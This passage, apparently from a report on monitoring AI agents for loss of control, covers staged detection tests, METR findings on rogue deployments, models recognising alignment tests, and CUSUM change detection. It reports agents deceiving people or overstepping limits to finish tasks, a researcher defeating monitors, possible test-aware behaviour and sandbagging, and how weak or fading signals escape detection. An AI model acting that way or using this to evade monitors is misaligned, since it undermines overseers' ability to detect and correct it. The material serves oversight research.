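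Planned tests can also measure detection. In the simplest design, an evaluator stages harmless but forbidden actions and counts how many the monitors catch, as in an audit of a disease reporting system. If the monitors catch 18 out of 20, the estimated detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 68 to 99 per cent. This estimate applies only to the kinds of action the evaluator thought to stage.

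METR did something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. METR therefore thinks it would be very difficult for current models to do the same, because they rely on written reasoning for hard tasks. No number of incident reports could have provided this evidence about detection, although one person's attempts don't give a precise detection rate.

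The report's main findings on the internal agents of the four participating AI companies fit the three-part state well. Unauthorised activity was plausible in early 2026. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Irreversible activity was not plausible, because the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

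METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. The absence of such cases is stronger evidence here than in public reports, because METR had access to internal models and unpublished company information.

These findings describe February and March. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so an analyst who used the March result unadjusted in November would be assuming that the state had not changed. METR suggests running such assessments periodically. Each one would provide a new observation, and the filter would rely on its process model only for the months in between.

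### When models recognise the test

A planned test shows how a model ordinarily behaves only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. In November 2026 METR published a research note on whether models can recognise alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The team used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart.

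A model that can recognise alignment tests may behave differently during them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 per cent of ordinary sessions and of tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises a quarter of the tests, the measured rate is 3 per cent. If its successor misbehaves just as often in ordinary sessions but recognises three quarters of the tests, the measured rate is 1 per cent. The threefold fall comes entirely from better test recognition, so a change in measurement error looks like a change in the hidden state, which is the model's tendency to misbehave.

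A model that can tell tests from real use may not act differently in them, and if it does, the bias could go either way. It might behave better in a test because its conduct will be judged, or worse because nothing real is at stake. An evaluator could estimate the effect by comparing the model's conduct in tests that it recognised and tests that it didn't. But the two groups of tests probably differ in other ways too, and the model's output may not show which tests it recognised. Deliberate underperformance on capability tests is hard to estimate for the same reasons.

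Records of ordinary use avoid artificial settings, and some of the 2026 searches examined past training runs that were real. A model can't tell which records someone will search later. But such searches are slow, and by the time they find something, the system may have had months to extend its access.

### How quickly a change can be detected

A company that monitors its agents continuously needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. A more sensitive rule reacts sooner but gives more false alarms. Statisticians study this trade-off as *quickest change detection*. They assume that the observations follow one distribution until some unknown moment and another afterwards, and they try to detect the change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms below an agreed rate.

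In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple procedure for factory inspection, now called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"). It keeps a running score of the evidence that a change has occurred. Let $f_0$ be the probability density of an observation before the change and $f_1$ the density after it. The score is

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln \frac{f_1(y_t)}{f_0(y_t)}\right)$$

and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold. An observation that is more likely after the change raises the score, and one that is more likely before it lowers the score. The score never drops below zero, so a long quiet period can't build up credit that would delay a later alarm.

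Suppose the observation is a daily index of suspicious activity, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the change raises its mean to 1. The daily addition to the score is then $y_t - 0.5$. It averages −0.5 before the change and +0.5 afterwards. A threshold of $\ln(1000)$, or 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms. After the change the score rises by half a point a day, so it takes about

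$$\frac{\ln(1000)}{0.5} \approx 14 \text{ days}$$

to reach the threshold. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are very rare, no procedure with the same false-alarm rate can do substantially better in the worst case. The formula is only an approximation at this rate. A threshold of about 5.1 is actually enough for one false alarm per 1,000 days, and the average delay is then between 10 and 11 days.

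Cutting the allowed false-alarm rate to a tenth adds only about five days to the delay in the formula, because the delay depends on the logarithm of that rate. The frequency of observation matters more. If the index were monthly and no more precise, a delay of 14 periods would be over a year.

Albert Shiryaev worked out a Bayesian version in the early 1960s. It starts with a prior probability that the change occurs in each period, updates the probability that the change has already happened, and sounds the alarm when that probability passes a threshold. The fault-and-alarm filter does the same calculation. An operator using it with a threshold of 0.90 would have waited for the second alarm. For loss of control, the operator could use a lower threshold when the activity might soon become irreversible, because a false alarm then does much less harm than a missed one.

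These results assume that the signal keeps its strength after the change. If the change raises the mean by $\delta$ standard deviations, each observation adds $\delta^2/2$ to the score on average, so the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. The formula gives a delay of 14 days for a shift of one standard deviation, 55 days for half a standard deviation, and 345 days for a fifth.

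The signal could also fade as the situation gets worse, for example because the agents become more capable or the monitoring weakens. Suppose the shift starts at one standard deviation and shrinks by 10 per cent a day. Without the floor at zero, the average score of a detector designed for a constant shift would rise for only seven days, peak at about 1.7, far below either threshold, and then fall. A detector designed for this exact rate of fading could use the later observations better, but all the observations together would provide only about 2.6 points of evidence on average. If random variation doesn't set off the alarm early, the system will probably never detect the change.

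Other signals become stronger as the state worsens. When an agent reaches more outside organisations, more people have a chance to notice, as Hugging Face did. METR judged that only small rogue deployments could have stayed hidden from an active investigation. A growing deployment would need more computing power and more access credentials, so a company could monitor the use of both alongside its agents' reasoning. The signal would still have to become clear before the operators lost the ability to shut the system down.
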